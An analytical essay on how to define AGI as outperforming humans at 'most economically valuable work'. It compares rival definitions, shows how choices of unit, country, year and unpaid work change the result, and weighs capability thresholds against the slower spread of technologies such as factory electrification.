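A separate criticism concerns values. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that measuring AGI by economically valuable work assumes that other work is less valuable. Under such a measure, a machine gets no credit for being able to raise children or look after a sick parent unless people are also paid to do that work. They find similar values in Nilsson's employment test and in Suleyman's challenge to make $1 million.

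Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and expresses approval of it, so no definition of intelligence can be neutral. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes an example of a definition that accepts this openly, "value-dependent cognitive performance". The researchers do not consider it a flaw that definitions involve value judgements. They object to companies presenting these judgements as technical matters, and they want more people to have a say in them.

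The criticism also applies to cognitive definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks without properly explaining why, and call this preference for mental over physical tasks another value judgment.

A definition can use paid work as its measure without implying contempt for unpaid work, just as a statistician can count paid nurses without implying that family carers are worthless. The criticism that this devalues unpaid work is stronger against a company that adopts the same measure as its goal, because the measure then influences what the company builds.

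### Scoring the charter against its rivals

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) compares these definitions systematically. It rates each one low, partial or high on five criteria to assess whether it could settle a public dispute over whether a system is AGI. The charter's wording gets "partial" on all five.

| Criterion | Why the charter gets "partial" | Levels of AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet |
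|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent people could agree on the result of a test | Measurable in principle, but hard to settle without deployment | Partial | High | High |
| Breadth is essential | "Most" work requires breadth, but the tester can choose the occupations | High | High | High |
| Clear about autonomy | Mentions autonomy but gives no condition to check | High | Partial | Partial |
| Clear about the standard of comparison | Implies human workers, but not which ones, or at what cost and quality | Partial | High | High |
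| Stable over time | No rule for updating the list of occupations | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The charter scores no higher than its rivals on any criterion, though it ties with Levels of AGI on three. It does better than the loose claim that a system is AGI because it outperforms humans at cognitive tasks, which gets "low" on four criteria and "partial" on the first.

Some of the ratings are debatable. A "high" on the first criterion requires a result that others could in principle reproduce, yet Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to make their own estimates of a system's score. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other judges would agree.

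The paper also examines who controls each definition but does not score it. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and could benefit from announcing AGI, which may attract investors, or from denying it, which may keep regulators away. That counts against the charter as a public standard, but Google DeepMind also builds some of the systems its own framework rates.

Aguilera Briones concedes one strong defence of economic definitions, that they connect an abstract debate to a measurable social consequence. On this view, a definition that refers to replacing workers measures "the thing society actually cares about". Aguilera Briones accepts that such a definition may suit a forecast about jobs, provided nobody presents it as a direct measurement of cognition.

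### How a defender would reply

A defender of the charter can agree that value is not a property of a machine. The charter uses value only to choose which work to test, and then measures how well the machine does that work. The town example shows that the choice of work should not shift with prices, but a tester can prevent such shifts by fixing the list of jobs and wages as of a particular date, much as Karnofsky did with the jobs of 2016.

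A defender of economic definitions can add that the non-economic ones also require someone to choose what counts. Hendrycks and colleagues picked ten abilities and left out movement, Morris and colleagues have yet to pick their tasks, and Chollet's critics can ask why puzzles should represent everything a person might learn. Wages at least reflect what millions of employers and customers chose to pay for, whereas a small group of researchers drew up each cognitive list. But wages aren't neutral either, because they also reflect bargaining power and custom, and people with more money have more influence over them.

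A more practical weakness of cognitive tests is that a system might pass them and still fail at work. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists base the concept of general intelligence on this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without referring to that literature. GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories, which suggests that abilities correlated in people need not be correlated in machines. This supports Ackerman's view that human ability tests are unsuited to judging whether a machine can replace a person.

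Small errors also matter more in long jobs. A system that gets 98% of steps right would do very well on most tests, but if a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the system finishes only 36% of jobs correctly. How a system tends to behave matters too. The Claude model that ran Anthropic's shop may have understood what a discount was, but it kept offering them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do. They also say that cognitive tests can't replace trials on real workflows, which can help predict economic effects.

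Finally, the defender can ask why anyone should care when a machine passes a cognitive threshold. Burnell and colleagues answer that matching all of human cognition would be a historic and philosophical milestone. That is a good reason for scientists to measure it, but it gives a finance minister little to act on. When Morris and colleagues explain why their Expert level matters, they mention job losses as more industries find that machines can replace their workers, so they rely on an economic threshold. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that to change society, a technology must not only be general but also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to other inventions.

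These replies work well for questions about employment but are less convincing when the question is what kind of system a laboratory has built, because a list of paid jobs is at best indirect evidence of that.

### A fast learner that costs too much

Imagine a machine that can learn any desk job in a week from the manuals and practice a new employee would get, and then do it as well as a good professional. It has no gaps in the ten abilities, but it costs $400 an hour to run, while a bookkeeper earns about $26.

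Hendrycks and colleagues would call this machine AGI, and Morris and colleagues would rate it at least Competent. Chollet would give it a very high score, because his measure accounts for knowledge and practice but not money. AI Impacts would not count it as high-level machine intelligence, which has to be cheaper than human workers. It would also fail Mann's hiring test in most jobs, since few employers would pay that much for a bookkeeper. Whether it meets the charter's definition depends on whether "outperform" includes cost.

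If the running cost halves every year, the machine will cost $25 an hour after four years and undercut the bookkeeper. AGI would then arrive in the first year under the cognitive definitions and in about the fourth under the definitions that include cost. For the bookkeeper, the later date matters more. But an AI company that pays its best researchers over $400 an hour could afford the machine from the start, and might use it to design a cheaper one.

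## What to count as "economically valuable work"

Whether a machine outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work depends partly on what is included in the total. A tester has to choose a unit to count in, the countries to include and the year of the figures, and decide whether to count unpaid work and work done away from a computer. Two testers who make these choices differently can reach different answers even if they agree about everything the machine does.

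Imagine an economy of 100 paid workers in five occupations:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Does AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and cleaning | 50 | $20,000 | $1.0 million | No |
| Care and trades | 20 | $50,000 | $1.0 million | No |
| Office support | 15 | $60,000 | $0.9 million | Yes |
| Software and finance | 12 | $150,000 | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Management | 3 | $200,000 | $0.6 million | No |

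The people in the last three rows work at computers. Without disputing anything in the table, a tester could report any of these results:

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 2 of 5 | 40% | No |
| Workers | 27 of 100 | 27% | No |
| Wages | $2.7 million of $5.3 million | 51% | Yes |
| Wages for computer work only | $2.7 million of $3.3 million | 82% | Yes |
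| Wages plus unpaid work at home, valued at $1.7 million | $2.7 million of $7.0 million | 39% | No |

The machine is the same in every row, but it does "most" of the work in only two. The result for wages would also satisfy a definition that accepts either measure, like Karnofsky's "jobs and/or wages", but only narrowly. If pay in software and finance were 10% lower, the share of wages would be 49%.

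### Occupations, workers, hours and tasks

The share of occupations in which AI outperforms people depends on how finely statisticians divide them, even if nobody's work changes. If they list software and finance separately, AI outperforms people in three occupations out of six, or 50%. If they also separate farming from cleaning and care from trades, the share falls to three out of eight, or 38%.

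Counting workers avoids this problem but gives someone who works ten hours a week the same weight as someone who works fifty. Counting hours accounts for this difference. If the farm workers and cleaners work 50 hours a week and everyone else works 40, AI outperforms people in 1,080 of the 4,500 hours, or 24%.

Counting tasks has the same problem as counting occupations, but worse, because somebody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose a database lists 20 tasks for each of five occupations, and AI outperforms people at 40 of the 100 tasks. If the editors describe the software and finance occupation in more detail, listing 60 tasks instead of 20, and AI outperforms people at all 60, the result becomes 80 out of 140, or 57%. A tester can reduce this effect by weighting each task by the time people spend on it.

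The tester also needs a rule for jobs that AI can only partly do because, as with the bookkeepers' 28 tasks, a share of tasks is not a share of jobs. Suppose AI outperforms people at 60% of the tasks in every occupation. The share of work at which AI outperforms people is then 60% if each task counts separately, 0% if AI has to be better at the whole job, and 100% if being better at more than half of a job's tasks is enough.

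### Wages and value added

Unlike wages, value added includes what owners earn from land, buildings, machines and patents. If owners in the example receive $3.5 million a year, value added is $8.8 million. Statisticians measure value added by business or industry, not by occupation, so the tester has to decide how to divide the owners' income among occupations. The result is still 51% if each occupation gets a share in proportion to its wages, 31% if none of the income goes to the work that AI does better, and 70% if all of it goes to software and finance.

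Farming shows how far an industry's share of workers can differ from its share of value added. According to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, 916 million people worked in agriculture in 2023, or 26.1% of world employment. But Vision IAS's *World Food and Agriculture 2024 Statistical Yearbook’ released by FAO* (2025) reports that agriculture has produced only about 4% of world GDP since 2000. On these figures, the average farm worker adds about an eighth as much value as the average worker elsewhere. A machine that outperformed every farm worker and nobody else would therefore cover about a quarter of the world's workers but only about 4% of its output.

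Counting workers gives a surgeon and a hospital cleaner equal weight, although employers pay the surgeon far more. Wages and value added fit "economically valuable" better, but they give very little weight to hundreds of millions of people whose work earns little. OpenAI used both value added and wages to choose the occupations for its GDPval benchmark.

### Jobs that people can do from home

Many readers of the charter take "economically valuable work" to mean work at a computer, so it matters how much of the economy such work makes up. The best-known estimate comes from a paper published during the pandemic. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) found that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages.

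They used O*NET surveys of workers in almost 1,000 occupations and set 15 conditions, any one of which ruled an occupation out. For example, an occupation failed if the average worker used email less than once a month, if most workers spent the majority of their time walking or running, or if handling objects was very important to the job. They combined the results with official 2018 figures for employment and pay. To calculate the share of wages, they assumed that people in every occupation worked the same number of hours.

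The gap between 37% and 46% exists because jobs that people can do from home usually pay more. In some cities it is wide enough to change the answer to a question about "most" work:

| Metropolitan area | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 51% | 66% |
| San Francisco | 45% | 58% |
| Boston | 44% | 55% |
| United States | 37% | 46% |
| Las Vegas | 30% | 37% |
| Cape Coral–Fort Myers | 28% | 34% |

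A system that outperformed people at all of these jobs and no others would do most of the work in San Francisco measured by wages, but not by number of jobs. It would do most of the work in San Jose by both measures, and in Las Vegas by neither. People who build AI in the San Francisco area may therefore see an economy around them that is unusually easy to automate with software.

Weighting by wages can also lower the share. In education, 83% of jobs met the conditions, but those jobs paid only 71% of the sector's wages.

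The national figures, 37% and 46%, are both below half, so on this estimate no system that works only through a computer could outperform people at most paid work in the United States, however good it was.

The estimate could be too high or too low for this purpose. Dingel and Neiman considered 37% an upper limit on the share of jobs people could do from home, because their conditions excluded only jobs with a clear obstacle. They counted 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. That seemed sensible when schools were teaching remotely, but supervising young children in a classroom is not computer work. Without the teachers, the share would drop by about six percentage points, to 31%.

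On the other hand, they counted whole jobs, and many of the jobs they excluded involve hours at a screen. A nurse has to be in the hospital, but a machine could do her record-keeping. They also excluded occupations in which dealing directly with the public is very important, although a machine can do that by telephone. Measured by tasks or hours, computer work could well make up more than 46% of the total, and a tester who wanted to rely on the figure would have to measure that share separately.

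Dingel and Neiman checked their method by rating for themselves whether each occupation could be done remotely. They agreed in about 85% of cases, so even careful people using the same list will classify some occupations differently. Their ratings were lower than the survey method's for office and administrative support (51% instead of 65%) and higher for architecture and engineering (88% instead of 61%).

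In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, they also warned against reading their percentages as shares of output. One reason is that jobs done at home and jobs done elsewhere depend on one another. For example, an architect's drawings are worth little if nobody can build the house.

### One country or the world

The charter refers to humans in general, but most of the detailed data on work are American. When Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries, they found that people could do over 40% of jobs from home in Sweden and Britain, but under 25% in Mexico and Turkey. In countries with less than a third of American income per person, the share may be only half the American share.

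The mix of jobs worldwide differs from that in a rich country. In 2019, services made up 51% of the world's jobs, agriculture 27% and industry 22%, according to International Labour Organization estimates republished in Voronoi's *The Service Sector now Represents about Half of Global Employment*. Services include nursing, hairdressing and driving as well as office work, so a system limited to computer work would cover much less than half of the world's jobs.

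A tester who uses world wages instead of world employment gives rich countries more weight. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers live in rich countries and earn $60,000 a year, while the other 80 live in poorer countries and earn $6,000. The 20 receive 71% of all wages. If $6,000 buys as much in the poorer countries as $15,000 does in the rich ones, adjusting for this lowers their share to 50%. The world's total wages therefore depend on how the tester converts currencies.

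Many workers have no wage to convert. Our World in Data's *Industry jobs as a share of total employment* (2025) explains that the ILO counts people as employed if they work "for pay or profit". This includes a farmer who sells her own maize but has no employer or salary. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* reports that informal employment, meaning work without contracts, protections or reliable income, made up 57.9% of employment worldwide in 2025, and nearly 90% in sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries. A tester would have to estimate what these people earn, probably from household surveys, or leave out more than half of the world's workers.

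The same occupation can also involve different work in different countries. Dingel and Neiman had to judge every country's jobs by American descriptions, and they acknowledged that the work probably varies with a country's income. An American farmer may spend much of the day driving a tractor, while a farmer in a poor country may do the same work with a hoe. Machines that "outperform" the second farmer have existed for a century, but she can't afford one.

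### Paid work and unpaid work

The charter requires only that the work be economically valuable, not that anyone be paid for it. Cooking dinner for one's family has economic value, since restaurants charge for it.

*Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) points out that, by national accounting convention, GDP includes food that farmers grow and eat themselves but excludes services that households provide for themselves. Oddly, if a family grows potatoes, cooks them and eats them, GDP includes the potatoes but not the cooking.

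Statisticians who value unpaid work at home usually start with a "third person" test, under which an activity counts as work if the household could hire somebody else to do it. Cooking and ironing count, but sleeping and watching television do not. With the *input* method, they price the work by multiplying the hours people spend on it by the wage of someone who does similar work for pay, and may add the cost of equipment such as ovens and cars. With the *output* method, they multiply the amount of the service produced by its market price and subtract the cost of the ingredients or fuel.

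Official estimates for 2024 differ a great deal:

| Country | Value of unpaid household work | Relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $5.6 trillion | 19% |
| South Korea | 582.4 trillion won | 23% |
| United Kingdom | £1.5 trillion | 52% |

The American figure follows from Bridgman's finding that household work makes up 16% of GDP once GDP includes it, and from the ordinary GDP of $29.3 trillion in the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025). The Korean figure comes from Kim's *女 가사노동 연 1646만원…男의 2.7배 ‘격차는 줄었다’*, a newspaper report on the official household account. The British figure comes from News Anyway's *Unpaid transport is biggest household service at £458 billion as volunteering rebounds* (2026).

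Relative to GDP, the British estimate of housework is two or three times the American and Korean ones, mostly because the methods differ. Unpaid childcare is worth 15% of GDP in the British account, but only about 2% in Bridgman's figures for the United States. The British statistics office, the ONS, counts all the time when children are outside formal care and somebody has to be responsible for them, and values it at childminders' hourly prices per child. A parent at home with two children for an hour therefore provides two hours of care. The American statisticians count the parent's hour once, and only if childcare is the main activity, a restriction that BEA (2022) adopts largely for practical reasons.

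Transport shows a similar gap, at about 16% of GDP in Britain and 3% in the United States. The ONS includes people driving themselves and uses taxi fares as one of its prices. Bridgman leaves out commuting and leisure trips because people can't send someone else to make those trips for them.

In the economy of 100 workers, any of these valuations would lower the share of work, by value, at which AI outperforms people from 51% to less than half. The share is 43% if unpaid work is worth 19% of total wages, and 34% if it is worth 52%. Unpaid work worth more than $100,000 is enough to bring the share below half, so the decision to include unpaid work matters more here than the value assigned to it.

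This assumes that AI outperforms people at no household work, which is too strict. AI might plan meals, fill in forms and order shopping. In Bridgman's figures, household management and shopping make up about a quarter of the value of household work. If AI did all of that better than people, its share in the example would rise from 39% to 45%. Even 45% is too high, because his "household management" includes gardening.

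Household work counts for more in tests that look at what people consume rather than what they produce. Bridgman estimates that it provides 30% of consumption in the United States, almost twice its share of output, because households don't produce factory equipment or government services.

Work can also move between unpaid and paid. When a family that used to cook starts ordering meals, "economically valuable work" in the narrow sense grows, even though people cook about as many dinners as before. Kim reports that unpaid work in South Korea fell from 23.8% of GDP in 2019 to 22.8%, partly because of delivery services and partly because of appliances such as clothes dryers. Bridgman found little sign of such a shift in the United States between 2003 and 2024. Over a decade or two, then, these shifts matter much less than where a tester draws the line between work that counts and work that doesn't.

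### The work of 1800

The share of work that machines do better than people depends on which year's work is counted, because people stop doing what machines do better. In 1800 most of the world's workers farmed, mostly with hand tools and animals. Suppose farming made up 75% of all work that year, and modern machines outperform people with scythes and flails at 80% of it. Nobody has exact figures for either. Modern machines would then outperform people at 60% of the work of 1800, even without counting spinning, weaving and carrying loads.

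Machines already outperform people at most of the work that was economically valuable in 1800, and did so long before computers could hold a conversation. Nobody would call tractors, threshers and power looms a general intelligence. The charter's requirement that AGI be autonomous excludes some of these machines, since a combine harvester, for example, usually has a driver. But one driver replaces dozens of reapers, and making a tractor steer itself doesn't bring it any closer to general intelligence.

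People whose ancestors reaped wheat now do other work, much of which did not exist in 1800. If a tester counts only the work people do today, tractors and power looms will appear to have automated almost nothing, because hardly anyone in a rich country still reaps or weaves by hand.

The choice of base year matters even within one person's career, not just over two centuries. The ILO estimates that agriculture fell from 44% of the world's jobs in 1991 to 27% in 2019, while services rose from 34% to 51%. A system that outperformed people at every service job and nothing else would cover just over half of the jobs of 2019, enough to count as "most", but only about a third of the jobs of 1991.

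OpenAI's 2018 charter does not specify which year's work its definition covers. It could mean the work people did in 2018 or the work they are doing when someone applies the test.

### Frozen, updated and chained lists

A tester can deal with these changes in one of three ways.

A *frozen* list keeps the work and its weights as they were in a particular year. This makes scores from different years easy to compare, but the list leaves out occupations that appear later, as Nilsson's would. After enough time, a collection of narrow machines could pass a test based on it, as with the work of 1800.

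A list *updated every year* shows how much of today's work machines can do, but it makes progress almost impossible to see. Suppose AI learns to do a tenth of all work in a year, and by the next year the people affected have moved to other work. The old tenth is no longer on the list, so when AI learns to do a tenth of what remains, the score is again 10%. The score could stay there for decades while machines took over one occupation after another, and AI would never be counted as doing "most" work.

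If the tester also updates wages, the score can even fall, as it did in the town where competition from a machine halved office pay. The same halving in the economy of 100 workers would lower the score from 51% to 34%.

A *chained* index combines successive lists. Statisticians use chaining to measure real output by calculating each year's growth with up-to-date prices and multiplying the results together. For example, FRED's *Real gross value added* (2025), an official series for American households, sets 2017 at 100 and gives 116.8 for 2023 and 119.0 for 2024, a rise of 1.9%.

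A tester could apply the same idea to AI. Each year, the tester would measure what fraction of the work that people did better the year before has passed to machines, then multiply together the fractions that remain. If machines take over 10% of the remaining work every year, people are left with 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% after two years and 48% after seven. The chained score for machines after seven years is 52%, even though the updated list gave 10% each year.

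The index includes new occupations and still records progress, and neither of the other methods does both. But its result is hard to interpret, because the 52% is not a share of any actual list of work. Nobody could check the figure by testing machines once at the end. An error in any year also carries into every later year. And if work that machines had taken over returns to people, for example because a regulator bans the machines, the tester needs another rule for adding it back.

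| Method | Makes easy | Makes difficult or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen list | Comparing machines over many years; settling a contract | Including new work; ruling out machines that only do obsolete jobs |
| Updated list | Describing the work people do now | Recording past progress; reaching "most" if people keep changing jobs |
| Chained index | Recording progress while the economy changes | Checking the result with a single test; explaining it to a court |

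Long historical series can also combine data that were classified differently. Our World in Data's *Share of employment in agriculture* (2026) joins modern ILO estimates to economic historians' reconstructions, and the countries it covers do not all use the same edition of the industrial classification. Our World in Data expects this to make little difference to a total as broad as agriculture. It would matter more for a list of a thousand occupations, because a new edition can split or merge dozens of entries.

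### Which total suits which purpose

A labour ministry planning help for people who may lose their jobs should count workers in its own country, update the list every year, and publish results by region, since an office district and a farming district will need different things. In the example, it has 27 people to help, and their 51% share of wages makes little difference to them. That share would be more useful to a finance ministry that depends on income tax.

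A contract should use a fixed list of occupations. This leaves out new occupations, but that does little harm over ten years. The parties should choose official wage data that neither of them can influence, name the release, and state that later revisions do not count. Paid work in one country is the sensible scope, because the data are best there. If a contract only repeats the wording of OpenAI's charter, as the 2019 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI does according to press reports, a judge will have to decide what the total includes.

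Researchers tracking what AI can do should also freeze the list, but they should make it much broader and include physical work and unpaid care, since they have no reason to select skills by price. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that leaving physical tasks out of a definition can influence which kinds of system people build. Because the list will age, researchers should replace it every five or ten years and test the same systems on both lists in the changeover year. If a system scores 62% on the old list and 48% on the new one, the 14-point drop comes from the change of list.

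Value added is the natural unit for forecasting economic growth, though the tester must then account for bottlenecks and for income from land and machines. None of these choices suits every purpose, and a company that announces a single percentage without stating its purpose has probably chosen the total that makes its result look best.

### What a definition should publish

Two testers will get the same number only if they make the same choices before they start. Aguilera Briones notes that even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves unstated which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side is allowed. "Economically valuable work" leaves more unstated. A usable definition would need to specify an answer for each row below. The answers on the right are examples, and others could be just as reasonable.

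| Choice | A possible published entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Wages, at the average for each occupation |
| Place | United States |
| Year and source | Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2025, first release, never updated |
| Scope | All work by employees, including physical work; no unpaid or self-employed work |
| List of tasks | O*NET, with the number of the release |
| Dividing wages among tasks | In proportion to the time people spend on each |
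| Partly automated jobs | Each task counts separately |
| Tasks nobody has tested | Count as work that people do better |
| "Most" | More than 50% |

The row on untested tasks is easy to overlook, but it can change the result a lot. Suppose a company tests its system on tasks that account for 30% of all wages, and the system outperforms people at two-thirds of them, weighted by wages. The company has shown that its system outperforms people at tasks that account for 20% of all wages. If it assumes that the system would do equally well on the untested tasks, it can report 67%. That assumption would be fair if the company had drawn the tasks at random, but not if it had picked the ones that were easiest to test on a computer.

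Dingel and Neiman come close to this standard. They named the release of O*NET they used, listed all 15 conditions, gave the year of the employment data, and published their code. A reader who disagrees with how they classified teachers can change that one entry and rerun the calculation.

A definition should also state who certifies the result and who may revise the definition. Both points appear in Aguilera Briones's audit of who controls a definition. Revision needs its own rule because official statistics can change. In its 2025 bulletin, the ONS valued Britain's unpaid household work in 2020 at 66% of GDP. According to News Anyway, the next release lowered the 2020 figure to 57%, after the ONS reviewed how it values the goods that households use up in doing the work. A definition tied to "the official figure" would have had two different totals for the same year.

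## Whether the threshold is what AI could do or what it has done

Two testers who agree on every item in that list can still disagree about when AI passes the threshold. If trials in 2027 show that a system can do bookkeeping well and cheaply, but firms don't hand over most of their bookkeeping until 2041, AI meets a capability definition 14 years before it meets an effect definition.

The main argument for setting the threshold at what AI could do is that it gives earlier warning. A government that wants to retrain clerks has to start before their employers dismiss them. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a non-profit that tests AI systems, quotes an early definition of this kind. Under that 1997 definition, AGI only had to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

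The argument for the later date is that capability is easy to claim. A company can choose its own test, and some obstacles, such as mislabelled files and old software, appear only when a real firm uses the system. Aguilera Briones thinks economic claims to AGI cannot be settled without evidence that machines have replaced labour.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject both dates as milestones. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

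Their reasoning, set out in a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, rests on four steps between a technical advance and its effects. Developers improve a model, somebody builds a useful product from it, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step limits how quickly the effects can arrive, and a better model removes only the first limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

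They think the charter's definition describes the state of the world, so testing a system against it in a laboratory is a "category error". For example, a system cannot do a medical researcher's whole job unless people let it experiment on patients, which they should not do. A laboratory also cannot imitate the mess of real workplaces well enough to show what a system could do there. But they concede that a definition based on impact does not help people anticipate that impact. On their view, people can recognise AGI only in retrospect.

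The point about workplaces is a good one, but testers don't have to wait until every firm has adopted AI. A trial on the real books of 200 firms drawn at random would expose most of the hidden obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their leaderboard for AI agents into a system that warns when agents reach the capability needed for large effects in particular fields. They call such thresholds necessary but not always sufficient. So their objection is to using a single threshold for all work and to treating the date of a capability as the date of its effects.

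### How long factories took to electrify

They most often compare AI to electricity, and the best records of electrification come from American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced. A steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

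At first, owners swapped the engine for a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor might drive over a thousand looms. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Only this last step let them put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work.

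In 1889 electric motors supplied about 0.3% of the power that drove factory machinery, judging by Devine's figures. The share was still under 5% in 1899, according to David (1990). It passed 50% around 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity from utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright don't attribute the faster growth to motors alone, because the end of mass immigration had also raised wages and changed how firms hired and organised workers.

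So the date on which electricity "arrived" in factories depends on the definition:

| What the definition requires | When factories met it |
|---|---|
| A motor can drive factory machinery | About 1883 |
| Electric power is usually cheaper than steam for small users | By 1891 |
| Motors drive most factory machinery | About 1919 |
| Factory productivity grows much faster | The 1920s |

Slow adoption explains only part of the 36-year gap between the first and third rows. In 1891 steam was still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power, so their owners had good reason to keep their engines. A capability definition with a condition on price would have given a later date for those plants and a shorter wait between capability and use.

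### Why AI could spread faster

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that firms can use a new AI model on the day of its release, on computers they already own, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of motors. An IMF article (2025) calls the productivity gains from information technology unprecedented in speed and size, compared with the early impact of steam. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix.

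Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it is unfair to compare ChatGPT's early growth with that of Instagram and Netflix. Instagram was of little use until a user's friends had joined, Netflix started with a limited catalogue and required a subscription, and ChatGPT apparently needed about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. They also distinguish access from use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day.

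Their own example also shows that usage can change quickly. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. No maker of motors could have changed the habits of hundreds of millions of customers with one update. Existing users can also do more with the same product. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* finds that the number of ChatGPT messages grew faster than the number of weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025.

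The second difference is that an AI agent can help with its own adoption, whereas people had to redesign factories around motors. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their work. An agent could do some of this by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records, testing itself on last year's invoices and drafting new instructions for the staff.

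How much this helps depends on where agents learn to handle unusual cases. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says they will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast they can learn. Ajeya Cotra asks whether they could instead transfer skills from fields where training data is easy to collect. If so, an agent might start a new job already knowing most of what it needs.

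Even then, the steps that agents cannot speed up would take up most of the remaining time. Suppose a hospital takes 30 months to adopt a system, 18 for technical work and 12 for contracts, insurers and regulators. If agents do the technical work ten times as fast, the total drops to 13.8 months, so adoption is only about twice as fast. Some institutions are much slower. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. The reply therefore seems strong for desk work in lightly regulated firms and weak for hospitals, courts and public agencies.

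### Capability and use in 2026

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question. Half of all firms would be using AI in roughly five years if the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points, or in roughly three if it kept growing at the same rate. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from under 5% of factory power to half. However, the Bureau counts firms rather than how much they use AI, so a firm that drafts one newsletter with AI counts the same as a firm that has automated its accounts. Electricity would also have seemed to spread faster if historians had counted factories with at least one motor.

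*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of companies (August 2026), found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting *any* effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%. This suggests that many agents have yet to do work that matters much to the business. Earnings are an imperfect test, though, as is the $100 billion profit threshold, because competition can force firms to pass the whole benefit on to customers.

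AI can increase coding much more than it increases the use of new software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who followed the effect of AI from writing code to releasing and downloading programs. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A tester who measured code could therefore find a large gain where one who measured use would find little. A likely reason, given in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, is that AI often speeds up a part of the work that was not the bottleneck. Someone still has to decide which programs are worth releasing, and users have limited time for new ones.

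Employment figures also have more than one possible explanation. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 19% gap between the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI and that of their peers. Firms could have produced this gap simply by hiring fewer beginners, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs.

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compare official employment figures for 2019 and 2024 in the occupations that scored highest and lowest for how far Microsoft's Copilot could help with the work. Employment rose by 4.05% in the 38 high-scoring occupations and fell by about 1.3% in the 35 low-scoring ones. The researchers conclude that exposure "does not map mechanically onto job loss", at least in the short run. Among the high-scoring occupations,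 the number of telemarketers fell by 51%, while the number of technical writers grew by 9% and the number of sales representatives for services grew by 14%.

That comparison starts three years before ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2024, the low-scoring occupations grew faster instead, by 5.7% compared with less than 2% for the high-scoring ones. The low-scoring group was still recovering from deeper pandemic losses, so this is not good evidence of displacement either. The data also end before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

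These figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view on timing, since use is growing but its measurable effects are small or confined to particular groups. The figures don't show whether the systems are failing at the work or firms are slow to give it to them.

### Definitions between the two

A definition can avoid the worst problems of both kinds of threshold by requiring a system to do the work under conditions an employer would accept. Such a feasibility standard has to specify a price, an error rate and how much supervision is allowed. For bookkeeping, it might require the system to keep the books at 200 randomly chosen firms for three months, make no more mistakes than the clerks, and cost less than they do, even with its supervisors' pay included.

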